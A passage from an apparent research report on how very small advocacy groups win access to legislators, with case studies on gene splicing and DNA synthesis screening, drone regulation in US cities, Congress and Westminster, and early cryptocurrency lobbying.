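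What staff say about donors seems to differ from what their offices do. Staffers gave political action committees no advantage in Michelle Chin's mock diaries, but donors got better access in Kalla and Broockman's experiment and in Liu's records. Staff may not notice that money affects them, and the person answering the survey may not be the one who decides whom the member sees.

What staff say about constituents matches what their offices do much more closely. The value of expertise is harder to judge. Committees regularly choose researchers to invite to exploratory hearings, but Wiener's invented group, which was unknown and uninvited, gained nothing by offering expert information.

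All these surveys depend on who responds, and the busiest staff, who turn away the most groups, are probably the least likely to answer.

### What the records leave out

Very small groups can easily be missing from lobbying registers. US organisations must register only if they spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying by their own staff, or $3,500 on an outside firm, according to *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026). The law does not count testimony at public hearings or campaigns that ask supporters to contact Congress as lobbying. A group of five could testify, organise thousands of letters and hold a few meetings a month without registering. Even among the citizen groups that Baumgartner and colleagues identified as major players, 39 percent had not registered.

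Some lobbying is also never recorded against the bills it concerns. *Which bills are lobbied?* (2020) describes a computer model that looked for signs of lobbying in US bills with no reported lobbying. The model estimated at least a 50% chance that lobbying had affected almost half of the more recent of these bills, taken individually. Registers can overstate contact with legislators too. Hye Young You found that almost half of reported lobbying on specific bills between 1998 and 2012 took place after Congress had passed them, when firms were trying to shape how agencies carried them out.

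Informal contact is even harder to trace. A conversation at a conference or a text message to a former colleague may matter more than a formal meeting, and a well-connected group will have more of both. *Implementing Automated Data Validation for Canadian Political Datasets* (2023) explains that Canada's federal and British Columbia registries do record individual contacts, including calls and emails. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) reports that members of the European Parliament in key positions have had to publish their meetings with lobby groups since 2019.

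UK government departments publish records of ministers' meetings, but MPs do not have to disclose theirs, so the only figure for how many MPs a campaign group has met is usually the group's own count. No public record shows how many other groups asked the same MPs for a meeting and got no reply.

Refused requests are the most serious omission, because without them nobody can calculate a small group's chance of getting a meeting. Liu's data include some, but only from paid lobbyists with foreign clients. Leaving out refusals makes small groups' access look easier than it is. The other main gap, the absence of unregistered groups, makes it look rarer.

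Lobbying records can also miss influence. *Access to Proposers and Influence in Collective Policymaking* (Judd 2022) presents a formal model in which a group has access to one politician who may get to propose a bill. Other politicians expect that politician's future proposals to favour the group, so they change what they propose and accept now. The group can affect the outcome without lobbying anyone, though the effect may harm the group.

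### Two hundred groups and ten successes

An invented example illustrates selection on success. Suppose 200 very small groups seek access, and each has a 5 percent chance whatever it does. About ten will succeed. The other 190 will give no interviews about their strategy, and some will have closed.

Suppose a journalist asks the ten successful groups about twenty habits, such as sending handwritten notes or hiring a former staffer, and that half of all 200 groups have each habit. If the habits are unrelated to each other, there is about a two in three chance that at least one of them will turn up in eight or more of the ten. That habit will seem to explain their success, although it made no difference.

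The interviews could be exactly the same if the method worked. The figures in both columns below are also invented. In each, ten groups succeed, and eight of them brought a draft bill to their first meeting.

| | Draft bill makes no difference | Draft bill helps |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that brought one | 160 | 100 |
| Of these, groups that got access | 8 (5%) | 8 (8%) |
| Groups that did not bring one | 40 | 100 |
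| Of these, groups that got access | 2 (5%) | 2 (2%) |

A researcher can distinguish the two cases only by including the groups that failed. This would mean listing the groups before anyone knew the outcome, for example from applications to a funder or the first year's responses to a public consultation, and then finding out what happened to all of them.

Repeated success is better evidence of an effective method than a single success is, but the difference is smaller than it seems. If each of the 200 groups has an independent 5 percent chance of success every year, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one will succeed two years running by luck. For three years running, the chance is about 2.5 percent. Even a three-year streak might not be due to the group's method, because a group that has met a legislator once is likely to find the second meeting easier to get.

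## Biotechnology: small groups in the debates over gene splicing and gene synthesis

Case histories may overrepresent successful campaigns, but they show the order of events, so they can rule out a campaign as the cause of a hearing that came before it. Biotechnology has two histories worth comparing. One began in the 1970s, when scientists learned to take DNA from one organism and insert it into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA or gene splicing. The other concerns companies that make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them.

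### A city council and a laboratory

Scientists in the field were the first to raise the alarm about recombinant DNA. In 1974 some of them called for a pause in certain experiments, and in 1975 participants at an international meeting at Asilomar, California, discussed the hazards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued safety guidelines in the summer of 1976. According to *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, the guidelines set conditions for some laboratory work and banned five types of experiment, including any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment. They applied only to research that NIH supported.

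That same summer Harvard was planning a special laboratory for the work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council held two hearings, on 23 June and 7 July, before overflow audiences. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account by activist scientists, says that an exposé in a local weekly newspaper helped bring about the hearings. At the second, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the council later added another three months, and that the witnesses included Harvard and MIT professors and deans. The critics lived and worked in the city, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was on their side, so they didn't need an organisation to be heard.

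They had less say over the rules. The council asked the city manager to set up a citizens' review board. His memo to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) says that some people wanted a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral residents. He decided against this, so neither camp had its own representatives on the board.

In February 1977 the council adopted the board's proposals. Dalton reported at the time, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, that Vellucci's amendment to ban the research had failed. The mayor then voted for the ordinance with everyone else. The research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some extra local rules, including a requirement that each institution write a manual of its procedures. Cambridge Day calls the ordinance the first local law of its kind in the country. The critics had won six months' delay and tighter rules, but Cambridge later became a centre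 of the biotechnology industry.

### The 1977 bills in Congress

Disputes like the one in Cambridge made many scientists want a federal law. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that researchers urged Congress in the spring of 1977 to set uniform national rules. A House bill would have extended the NIH safety requirements to privately funded work for two years, according to *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper Zimmerman wrote for the subcommittee in charge of the bill.

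Senator Edward Kennedy's bill worried scientists much more. It would have created an 11-member national commission with six members from outside biology. Harlyn Halvorson, the president of the American Society for Microbiology, criticised it. In June, 137 delegates at the Gordon Conference, a scientific meeting, signed a letter to Congress opposing the bill. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, which reported the letter, predicted that it would have little effect on politicians whose constituents had read frightening newspaper stories. That prediction was too pessimistic, because Congress passed none of the bills.

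Universities also gained access to the drafting of legislation. Harvard wanted federal rules to override local ones, and withdrew its support for the House bill when an amendment weakened that provision. Harley Staggers, who chaired the full committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, staffers complained that the university's draft contained procedural errors, and the subcommittee chairman wrote an alternative.

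The critics had been important earlier. A 1976 article in the *New York Times Magazine* by the biochemist Liebe Cavalieri suggested that gene-splicing research might cause outbreaks of infectious cancer. Reason's 1985 article *Fear and Loathing of Biotech's Bright Future* calls this idea outlandish but says that the uproar led to congressional hearings in 1976 and 1977. Within about a year, the most effective lobbyists were scientists and universities that opposed strict rules. This fits the prediction that small groups lose ground as larger organisations arrive. But scientists were also learning that the work was safer than they had feared, and legislators might have lost interest even if nobody had lobbied them. Zimmerman himself wrote in 1984 that it would be hard to insist that a law had been necessary.

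### Jeremy Rifkin's foundation

Jeremy Rifkin was a minor figure in these debates. He had campaigned against the Vietnam War and run an organisation that offered a left-wing alternative to the official celebrations of the US bicentennial. In 1977 he renamed it the Foundation on Economic Trends, and he spent much of the next decade trying to stop genetic engineering altogether.

In 1985, according to Reason, the foundation consisted of Rifkin, a co-director and several part-timers in a small suite of offices in Washington. Its budget was about $100,000 a year, which Rifkin said came from his book royalties and lecture fees. He gave about 50 lectures a year at $2,000 or more each, which alone could have covered the budget. Time's *The Most Hated Man in Science* later reported three attorneys on the staff. Reason, which was hostile to Rifkin, says that he nevertheless routinely testified before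 federal bodies, including a House science subcommittee, and regularly attended meetings of the NIH committee that reviewed recombinant DNA experiments.

In June 1983 Rifkin published a resolution calling on Congress to prohibit genetic changes that people would pass on to their children. Its signers included the president of the Southern Baptist Convention, the head of the National Council of Churches, more than 20 Catholic bishops, the evangelist Jerry Falwell and the chaplain of the US Senate. *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* (Christianity Today, 1983) reported that Rifkin had written the text himself and put the number of signers at about 60. *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* (Hilts, 1983) put it at about 75.

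Some signers seemed not to agree with all of the resolution. Wolfe Kelman, who headed an association of Conservative rabbis, told Hilts that he wouldn't object to work of direct benefit to a living person. A spokesman for Falwell's Moral Majority said much the same about curing disease. Neither comment necessarily conflicts with a ban on inherited changes, so the two may have misunderstood what the resolution covered. Other signers later disowned a "theological letter" that Rifkin had attached to it. A small group can collect impressive names quickly if it writes the statement itself, but the names help less if reporters call the signers and hear something different.

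The resolution got a lot of press coverage but did not lead to a ban. That year the House passed Al Gore's bill to create a commission on human genetic engineering, but it never became law. Budiansky (1984), in *Watch on human experiments*, reports that the NIH committee formally required its own review of human experiments and set up a working group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists to examine them. He attributes this largely to the closure of a presidential commission on bioethics, which had left nobody watching the field.

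### What a lawsuit could do

The foundation had much more effect in court. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California at Berkeley, had removed a gene from a bacterium that helps frost form on leaves. They wanted to spray the altered bacteria on crops in northern California, in what would be the first approved outdoor test of an engineered microbe. In October 1982 the NIH committee backed them by only 7 votes to 5, with two abstentions, and the director asked for more work. The scientists cut the sites from six to one, the committee then voted 19 to 0 in favour, and the director approved the test in June 1983. NIH had invited public comments on the original proposal and received none.

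That September the foundation, two environmental groups, Rifkin and another individual sued. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. They had to prove only that NIH had not studied the bacterium properly, not that it was dangerous. On 18 May 1984, a week before the test was due, a judge blocked it and barred NIH from approving any other releases.

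The appeals court upheld the order against the Berkeley test in February 1985 but lifted the wider ban. The judges found that NIH's written record on whether the bacteria might spread was a single sentence, copied almost word for word from the scientists' application. They called the agency's environmental assessment "wholly inadequate".

Litigation attracts very small groups because a court has to deal with a valid claim and the agency has to answer it, whereas a congressional office can ignore an email. A foundation with two directors forced the federal government and a large university to defend themselves in writing. In February 1984 it also won an order that stopped the NIH committee from discussing a similar proposal from a company in a closed session until the agency had given proper notice and explained the need for secrecy. Budiansky points out that the judges acted on the technicalities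 of the complaint and not its substance.

This was access to judges and regulators, though, and the court could only make NIH do a proper study, not ban the technology. The company Advanced Genetic Sciences got a permit for its version of the test from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and a judge upheld the permit in March 1986, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). That December another judge dismissed Rifkin's suit against the government's new biotechnology rules, according to Byrne's *Suits on Biotech Rules Dismissed*. The bacteria were sprayed on a field in 1987, about three years after the Berkeley test was due, and Time reports that they proved harmless.

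### Whether the lawsuit produced the hearings

It is tempting to say that Rifkin's lawsuits and publicity forced Congress to hold hearings. The dates support this only in part.

| Date | In the press and the courts | In the House of Representatives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June 1983 | Press reports of the religious leaders' resolution | |
| 22 June 1983 | | Hearing on the environmental implications of genetic engineering |
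| September 1983 | The foundation sues NIH | |
| February 1984 | Court order against the closed session | Subcommittee report urges a moratorium on releases |
| May 1984 | Judge blocks the Berkeley test | |
| 4 March 1986 | | Hearing on the EPA's review of the bacterium |

The first hearing took place almost three months before the lawsuit, according to its record, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Environmental implications of genetic engineering* (1983). The religious leaders' resolution came only two weeks before the hearing, which left little time to arrange a joint hearing of two subcommittees, and it was about a different subject, human heredity. The subcommittees more likely held the hearing because NIH had just started to approve outdoor tests.

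The subcommittee's report of February 1984 appeared during the lawsuit but followed from work begun the previous summer. It also helped the foundation, because the appeals judges quoted it several times, including its description of releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk" and its finding that the NIH committee lacked the expertise to judge them. Congress seems to have influenced the court at least as much as the reverse.

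The lawsuit better explains the 1986 hearing. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Ice-minus* (1986) takes its title from the bacterium's nickname, which few people outside plant pathology would have known without the publicity around the case. But the company's own conduct may have mattered as much. According to Synapse's *Frosty plants* (2024), a reprint of a student newspaper's report, the company was in trouble over its testing that year, denied the charge, and faced new EPA reviews before it could get another permit.

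### Whether Rifkin distorted the risk

Critics thought Rifkin's group had frightened people about very little. Alexander Capron, who had directed the presidential bioethics commission, compared the 1983 resolution to "crying fire in a crowded theater". The biologist David Baltimore told Hilts that engineering human development was many years away, and accused the signers of being willing to let future children suffer. He agreed with much of the resolution "on technical grounds", but instead of a ban he wanted a commission to monitor the science.

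Some of the evidence against Rifkin comes from his own statements. He told Reason that the frost experiment was "probably benign" and that he had opposed it partly because it was the first of its kind and gave him a chance to set legal precedents. His claims of support were not always reliable. In 1984 he protested against an experiment on the toxin that causes dysentery and listed the arms control negotiator Paul Warnke first among his supporters. Warnke told Budiansky that he had not endorsed Rifkin's remarks and had no view on the research itself. The NIH committee voted 22 to 0 against Rifkin's request to ban all transfers of genes between mammal species.

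Appeals judge George MacKinnon complained about "delaying tactics". He thought that if the foundation had objected while NIH was considering the test, the scientists would probably have answered the objection and everyone might have avoided the lawsuit. The other judges replied that NIH had known about the possibility of spread and failed to examine it, so it could hardly claim to be surprised by the objection. They added that a notice in the government's daily gazette should not limit access to the courts to people who read it every day.

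The 1987 test caused no harm, which shows that Lindow was right about his bacterium. It is weaker evidence on whether NIH should have studied the risk first, because a single trial would probably not reveal an unlikely but serious danger. Not every scientist Rifkin targeted rejected his concerns. W. French Anderson, who worked on gene therapy at NIH, told Time that in private the two of them agreed almost exactly, but that Rifkin would say whatever got attention.

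Other campaigners found Rifkin useful but kept their distance from him. An official of the Environmental Policy Institute, which saw benefits in biotechnology, told Reason that he had been important in stimulating public debate. Lauren Kenworthy of the Natural Resources Defense Council said he was useful because he "defines the left field". A group that wants moderate regulation can look more reasonable when another demands a ban, so Rifkin may have improved other groups' access to legislators.

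### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In 2002 researchers made poliovirus from chemicals, using its published genetic sequence. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace the present concern about synthetic DNA to that experiment and say that private organizations took the first steps to prevent misuse. The usual proposal is screening, in which a company checks each order for known dangerous sequences and confirms that the customer is legitimate.

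The government adopted a screening framework in 2024. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a May 2025 executive order that directed officials to add enforcement to the framework and to plan for laboratories without federal funding. By then, fears that AI could help people design dangerous organisms had made the subject more urgent. In December 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on biosecurity and AI, and six weeks later Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make screening compulsory.

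Several organisations pressed for compulsory screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear, biological and AI risks, published detailed proposals. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the Senate bill, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group (Rocco, *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*). Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised an open letter to Congress in June 2026.

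None of these is clearly a very small group. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has too many staff, and the Johns Hopkins center is part of a university. The think tanks work on many subjects, so perhaps only a few people at each spend much time on DNA. The case is better evidence of what a few specialists can do inside an established organisation than of what a group like Rifkin's can do.

| Measure | What it would do | Position in late 2026 |
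|---|---|---|
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029) | Support voluntary screening standards | The House listed an amended text for the floor in July |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | Require the Commerce Department to write binding rules | Pending after referral to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 10197 | Improve the security of DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | Pending after referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
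| White House policy of 5 November 2026 | Require federally funded life scientists to buy from certified suppliers | Taking effect in stages, with full force in October 2027 |

The June letter shows how much support the idea had gathered. Its 69 signers included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a newsletter from NSCEB (2026), a national commission on biotechnology. Executives from gene synthesis companies also signed (Quartz, 2026). The letter can't have caused the Senate bill, which was already four months old, but it may have helped the House bill, introduced almost three months after the letter.

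Public records show who endorsed the bills much more clearly than who drafted them, so it is hard to tell who shaped the wording. The advocates' proposals are specific enough for legislators to use. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative asks Congress to merge the two bills that would make screening compulsory, cover every supplier, give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules, and have the government's standards institute test the screening software. The Initiative wants the merged bill to become law early in the next Congress. The present bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

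### Two routes compared

Rifkin wanted to stop an industry, and the scientists, companies and agencies involved all resisted him. He got a delay, an order for a proper assessment and a lot of publicity. NIH also began work on general standards for releases, which it had put off since 1978. Some researchers postponed other field tests until the law was clearer. Reason names a Stanford trial of altered corn among the postponed tests, although the appeals court says practical problems had stopped a similar Stanford test before anyone sued.

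Advocates of screening asked for something that many companies already did. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that major American synthesis firms have endorsed a law covering the whole market, because firms that screen have to compete with others that save money by skipping it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support among the reasons for the idea's progress, along with national security concerns in both parties and biosecurity incidents. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which the industry could shape the rules to suit itself.

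The senators already wanted a security bill, and the specialists could tell them what it should contain. This is close to the theory that lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them. The senators' existing support makes the advocacy groups' influence harder to prove, since officials and companies might have reached much the same policy without those groups. Rifkin's effect is easier to see, because NIH had approved the Berkeley test and, without him, would have let it go ahead in May 1984.

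Finding offices willing to help did not guarantee the advocates a law. The White House issued its policy 15 months after the executive order's deadline, and a future president can change that policy. Some of the resistance came from members of Congress who wanted the same safety without mandatory rules. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents its voluntary bill as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". The dispute was over who should have to screen, and the advocates were criticized much less than Rifkin for exaggerating the danger.

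Baumgartner and Jones would expect early definitions of a technology to last, and NIH's 1976 approach has. NIH treated recombinant DNA as a question of laboratory safety and attached its rules to research money. Private companies followed the rules voluntarily, and the 1977 bills would have made them compulsory for everyone. The 2026 White House policy still depends on federal funding, and the pending bills would again extend the rules to everyone else. This approach came from scientists and their funding agency, while Rifkin's view of the technology as a moral wrong never got into the rules. It may also have lasted simply because a president can attach conditions to grants without asking Congress, but regulating a private laboratory takes a law.

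## Drones: small groups in city councils, Congress and the UK Parliament

Campaigners on drones had more places to be heard than campaigners on gene splicing had. In the early 2010s, some people worried about armed drones abroad, others about police surveillance at home, and model aircraft hobbyists about new restrictions on flying. In February 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, to let drones fly much more widely. American campaigners could take their case to a city council, a state legislature or Congress, and British ones could go to Parliament. Their success depended heavily on which of these they chose.

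### One evening in Charlottesville

On 4 February 2013 the city council of Charlottesville, Virginia, voted 3 to 2 for what supporters believed was the first resolution against drones in any American city. Most of the wording came from the Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties nonprofit based near the city, whose president, the lawyer John Whitehead, had sent the council a model resolution in January. The Rutherford Institute's *Anti-drone fight comes to city, Albemarle*, a local news story, reports that three of the five councillors soon took an interest.

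David Swanson, an anti-war writer who lived in the city, had a more ambitious draft. In *First City in US Passes Resolution Against Drones*, Swanson (2013) describes how he and a few other residents spoke at a council meeting in January. He then wrote a column for the local newspaper, asked people to phone and email the councillors, and put a giant model drone in front of City Hall the day before the vote. Supporters packed the meeting, and nobody had organised a lobby against the resolution.

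The council put Swanson's draft on its agenda, which is remarkable access for one resident, but passed a version of the institute's text. That version left out his demand that the federal government stop killing people with drones outside the courts and his proposal for a local ordinance. Dede Smith, one of his supporters on the council, told him that "we don't own the air". She and Dave Norris, another supporter, wanted to stop the city buying drones, but a different councillor thought the fire department might need one someday. The third supporter, Satyendra Singh Huja, had at first preferred the institute's draft unchanged.

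The three councillors who voted for the item had also put it on the agenda, so the public campaign probably changed no votes, though it may have kept those three from wavering. They were easy allies, since the same council had passed a resolution a year earlier calling for an end to drone wars.

The vote had little legal effect. The council asked Congress and the state to keep information gathered by domestic drones out of court and to ban drones armed for use against people. It endorsed a proposed two-year moratorium for Virginia and pledged not to use the city's own drones in similar ways. Some coverage overstated the vote's effect. The Los Angeles Times' *City in Virginia passes anti-drone resolution* reported that the council had ordered a moratorium on drones across the city.

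### Model bills and the rush in the states

A model bill is a text that a group writes for any legislature to adopt. It takes little work because the group drafts it only once, and outsiders can detect copying by comparing texts. When Woodstock, New York, became the eighth place to pass a resolution, its text warned of a threat to "the privacy and Constitutional rights of the American people", according to War Is Crime's *Woodstock Becomes Eighth City to Pass Anti-Drone Resolution*. Charlottesville had used almost the same words. In Truthout's *A New Model Drone Resolution*, Swanson cheerfully admitted taking material from the institute, another activist and several cities.

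Shared wording is good evidence that a group influenced the text but weaker evidence that it influenced the decision, because a councillor who already wanted a resolution could have found another draft.

The institute also offered a model act to all 50 state legislatures, where other groups were active too. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a large national organisation, had lobbyists in state capitols, and by the end of February the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers had adopted its own model bill. The ACLU (2013) counted about 96 bills in 43 states that year. Its final chart, in Bohm's *Status of Domestic Drone Legislation in the States* (2013), adds North Carolina to the eight states it first listed as passing laws. The California State Assembly's *Recent State Drone Legislation* gives a higher figure from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which also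 counted laws that only funded drone programmes.

| Count | States where members introduced measures | States that passed laws |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU review, 2013 | 43 | 8 |
| Bohm's final chart, 2013 | 43 | 9 |
| California State Assembly, 2013 | 43 | 13, of which 9 restricted drones |
| ACLU, 2014 | 36 | 4 |

The ACLU thought eight was remarkable for a first session, since bills often take years to pass. But only about one bill in ten became law in 2013, and the ACLU (2014) found that legislatures moved more slowly the following year.

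The federal law of 2012 is more likely than Charlottesville to have started the rush of state drone bills, because it gave legislators in every state the same reason to act at the same time. Some bills were already advancing before Charlottesville's council acted. Bohm (2013) reports that Florida's bill had passed several Senate committees in January. Virginia's moratorium had also cleared committees in both houses by the day the council endorsed it.

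The states' main approach also differed from Charlottesville's. Six states required police to get a warrant before using a drone to gather evidence, with exceptions for emergencies. The ACLU was urging its supporters to back that rule, while the institute's text would have kept drone evidence out of court altogether. A few towns adopted the small institute's wording, but state laws ended up closer to what the larger ACLU wanted.

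### A hobby with members in every district

The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, which alarmed privacy campaigners, also gave hobbyists a victory. Section 336 barred the FAA from making any new rule about model aircraft flown purely for recreation. The aircraft generally had to weigh no more than 55 pounds, and the flyer had to follow the safety guidelines of a "nationwide community-based organization". The obvious candidate was the Academy of Model Aeronautics, which had lobbied for the exemption, so Congress had in effect given the Academy's safety code a place in federal law.

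The Academy is not a very small group. It runs a museum, a magazine and a flying site from its headquarters in Indiana. Its staff was small compared with an airline's or aircraft maker's lobby, but it had well over 100,000 members in clubs across the country. Even 100,000 members would average about 230 per House district, about ten times the number of callers it took to influence a state legislator in the Michigan experiment. Few voters had any reason to object to model aeroplanes in 2012, so most legislators also risked nothing by granting the request.

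Cheap drones changed that within a few years, because millions of people could buy one and fly it the same day without joining a club or reading a safety code. In December 2015 the FAA began requiring owners of small drones to register. John Taylor, a hobbyist who represented himself, challenged the rule, and in May 2017 the D.C. Circuit struck it down for model aircraft because of Section 336. Like Jeremy Rifkin, he needed a valid legal claim more than an organisation. His victory was shorter-lived than Rifkin's, because Congress restored registration that December in the annual defence bill.

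In October 2018, when Congress renewed the FAA's legal authority, it repealed Section 336. Security agencies wanted to be able to identify drones in flight, and companies that hoped to fly commercially did not want to share the air with people the FAA could not regulate. Recreational flyers now had to pass a knowledge test and stay below set altitudes. The Academy kept part of its role, since flyers still have to follow a community organisation's guidelines, but the organisation has to develop them with the FAA.

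Congress has to renew the FAA's authority every few years, so opponents can attack a win from one renewal in the next, when they may be better organised. The exemption didn't settle matters in the states either. By April 2013, Hanson had already listed about a dozen states in *AMA in Action* with drone bills for the Academy's members to watch.

### An all-party group in Westminster

British campaigners could work through an all-party parliamentary group, an informal club of MPs and peers from different parties who share an interest, which has no close equivalent in a city council. Such a group has no official status, cannot summon witnesses, and gets no staff from Parliament. Its officers must be parliamentarians, and after each general election the group has to hold a new first meeting and apply to register within 28 days, according to the form that the All-Party Parliamentary Health Group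 (2024) submitted.

Outside organisations usually provide the money or staff for all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs). openDemocracy's *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* puts donations to all APPGs at more than £25 million over four years. A supporting organisation can gain a regular reason to contact members, speakers' slots inside Parliament, and allies who will table questions. This support can last for many years. BASIC's *APPG on Global Security and Non-Proliferation to Close After 24 Years* (2024) records that BASIC, a small security think tank, supplied that group's clerk from January 2000 until the group closed.

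The group on drones launched on 17 October 2012 with Tom Watson, a Labour MP, as president and the Conservative Zac Goldsmith as a vice president. Ross (2012) reports that Chris Cole of Drone Wars UK and the director of the legal charity Reprieve briefed the politicians. Drone Wars UK campaigns against armed drones, and its page *The Drone Wars Team* lists one full-time employee and two who work three days a week. The launch therefore gave Cole an audience of members who had come to hear about his subject.

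Drone Wars UK didn't run the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) on Drones, which had its own staff. The APPG's coordinator and researcher, funded by charitable grants, became in practice parliamentary insiders. The group's *The UK's Use of Armed Drones* (2018) names both and thanks the Open Society Foundations for support. The register entry copied in Parallel Parliament's *Drones and Modern Conflict APPG* shows £64,850 from two charitable trusts between July 2021 and April 2022. It also lists the coordinator at an MP's office, with a parliamentary email account.

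For the 2018 report, which followed a two-year inquiry, they used the position to recruit a former director of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, as chair. Retired air marshals and a general gave evidence. Few very small groups could get such witnesses under their own name, and a minister would find such a report harder to dismiss as the work of peace campaigners.

The government still had not granted the main request, for basic facts about where and how Britain used its drones. Cole had already asked the Ministry of Defence for the date and province of each weapon launched from a British Reaper drone in Afghanistan, and in October 2013 the First-tier Tribunal (2013) refused his appeal. The panel read a supporting statement from Watson but gave far more weight to a squadron leader who had flown Reapers.

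The all-party group's 19 recommendations included publishing the number of drones deployed. Two years later its co-chair, Baroness Stern, asked whether drones had flown outside Operation Shader, the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and ministers declined to answer. Stern (2021), in *The Importance of Transparency for Parliament's Democratic Oversight of Military Operations*, described these refusals in support of Drone Wars UK's next tribunal case. Drone Wars UK's *Tribunal upholds MoD refusal to disclose details of UK Reaper drone missions* (2023) reports another defeat for the organisation.

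The campaigners had limited influence on members, who asked questions and made arguments that they might not have made otherwise. They had very little influence on the ministry, which had far more information than Cole did and could refuse to share it.

The all-party group also depended on a few people. According to the APPG on Drones and Modern Conflict's *Annual General Meeting 2023* (2023), seven parliamentarians attended the July meeting, where they dropped "Drones" from the name and put finding more varied funding on the next agenda. The group's chair, Stewart McDonald, lost his seat the next year. In December 2025 Parallel Parliament's *Modern Conflict APPG* listed University College London as secretariat and 48 members, still including Stern, a founding member. Alex Sobel, who introduced ControlAI's bill, had been a vice chair from 2021 to 2024. A legislator who helps campaigners on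 one technology may therefore be worth approaching about another.

Industry can use the same route, usually with more money. ARPAS-UK (2019), the drone trade association, reported attending a meeting of the drones group where two of the three guest speakers came from companies. Amin, McIntyre and Geoghegan, in *Controversial MPs' group shuts down after Israeli arms cash probe*, describe a defence technology group that a former ministerial adviser set up in November 2024. Within weeks it registered more than £60,000 from arms companies, about as much as the drones group received from its trusts over nine months. Companies could join for £1,499 or £5,000. The defence group dissolved while Parliament's standards commissioner was investigating whether it had taken money from a foreign state.

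### Chinese-made drones

The American debate about drones has since shifted from police surveillance to concern that China could obtain data from them. DJI, a Chinese company, makes most of the small drones that Americans fly. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to add DJI to a list of communications equipment that the government considers a security risk. New models of equipment on the list cannot get the approval they need for sale. Congress passed a milder measure in that December's defence law, which gave a national security agency a year to review equipment made by DJI and another Chinese company, Autel. If no agency did the review, both companies' equipment would go on the list automatically.

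In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which keeps the list, went further and added all new models of foreign-made drones and their critical parts. The following month it temporarily exempted drones that the Pentagon had cleared and those with enough American content. People could still fly drones they already owned, and shops could still sell models approved earlier.

Domestic manufacturers stood to gain from limits on Chinese competitors, and their trade association had campaigned for them. Police departments, farmers and small drone businesses stood to lose cheap equipment, and their objections may help explain why Congress chose a review over an immediate ban. But a fire chief or a farmer is a constituent with a practical problem, and so has a different claim on a legislator's time than a campaign group does.

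Very small groups had few openings at the decisive stage. The commission acted on a security assessment from the executive branch, so there was no committee vote to influence and no draft clause for a sympathetic staffer to circulate. In 2013 a privacy campaigner could speak directly to council members at a meeting. By 2025 the people deciding which drones Americans could buy were relying partly on classified evidence, which small groups could not see or rebut.

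## Cryptocurrency: from a handful of experts to a large lobby

The same few people represented cryptocurrency in Washington from the first congressional hearing until well after the industry had built its own lobby. A cryptocurrency is digital money that a network of computers keeps track of, with no bank or company in charge. The first, Bitcoin, appeared in 2009, and four years later very few people in Washington could explain it to a legislator. By 2026 crypto companies had spent more on the midterm elections than any other corporate interest.

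### How Jerry Brito came to testify

One of the few experts was Jerry Brito, who ran the technology policy programme at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Brito recalls in *Bitcoin's DC Debut* that he learned about Bitcoin from a podcast in February 2011. He asked around Washington, found that neither think tanks nor government agencies knew much about it, and wrote an article for *Time* that April. People began calling him with questions. In the spring of 2013, staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee asked him to come in to talk.

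The request began with John Collins, a young aide to the committee's chairman, Tom Carper of Delaware. Collins had become interested in Bitcoin and asked to look into it. *Mr. Bitcoin Goes to Washington* (2018), a history of the lobby in the online cryptocurrency magazine BreakerMag, reports that Carper was baffled by Bitcoin but told Collins to go ahead. The committee then wrote to federal agencies to ask about their policies on it.

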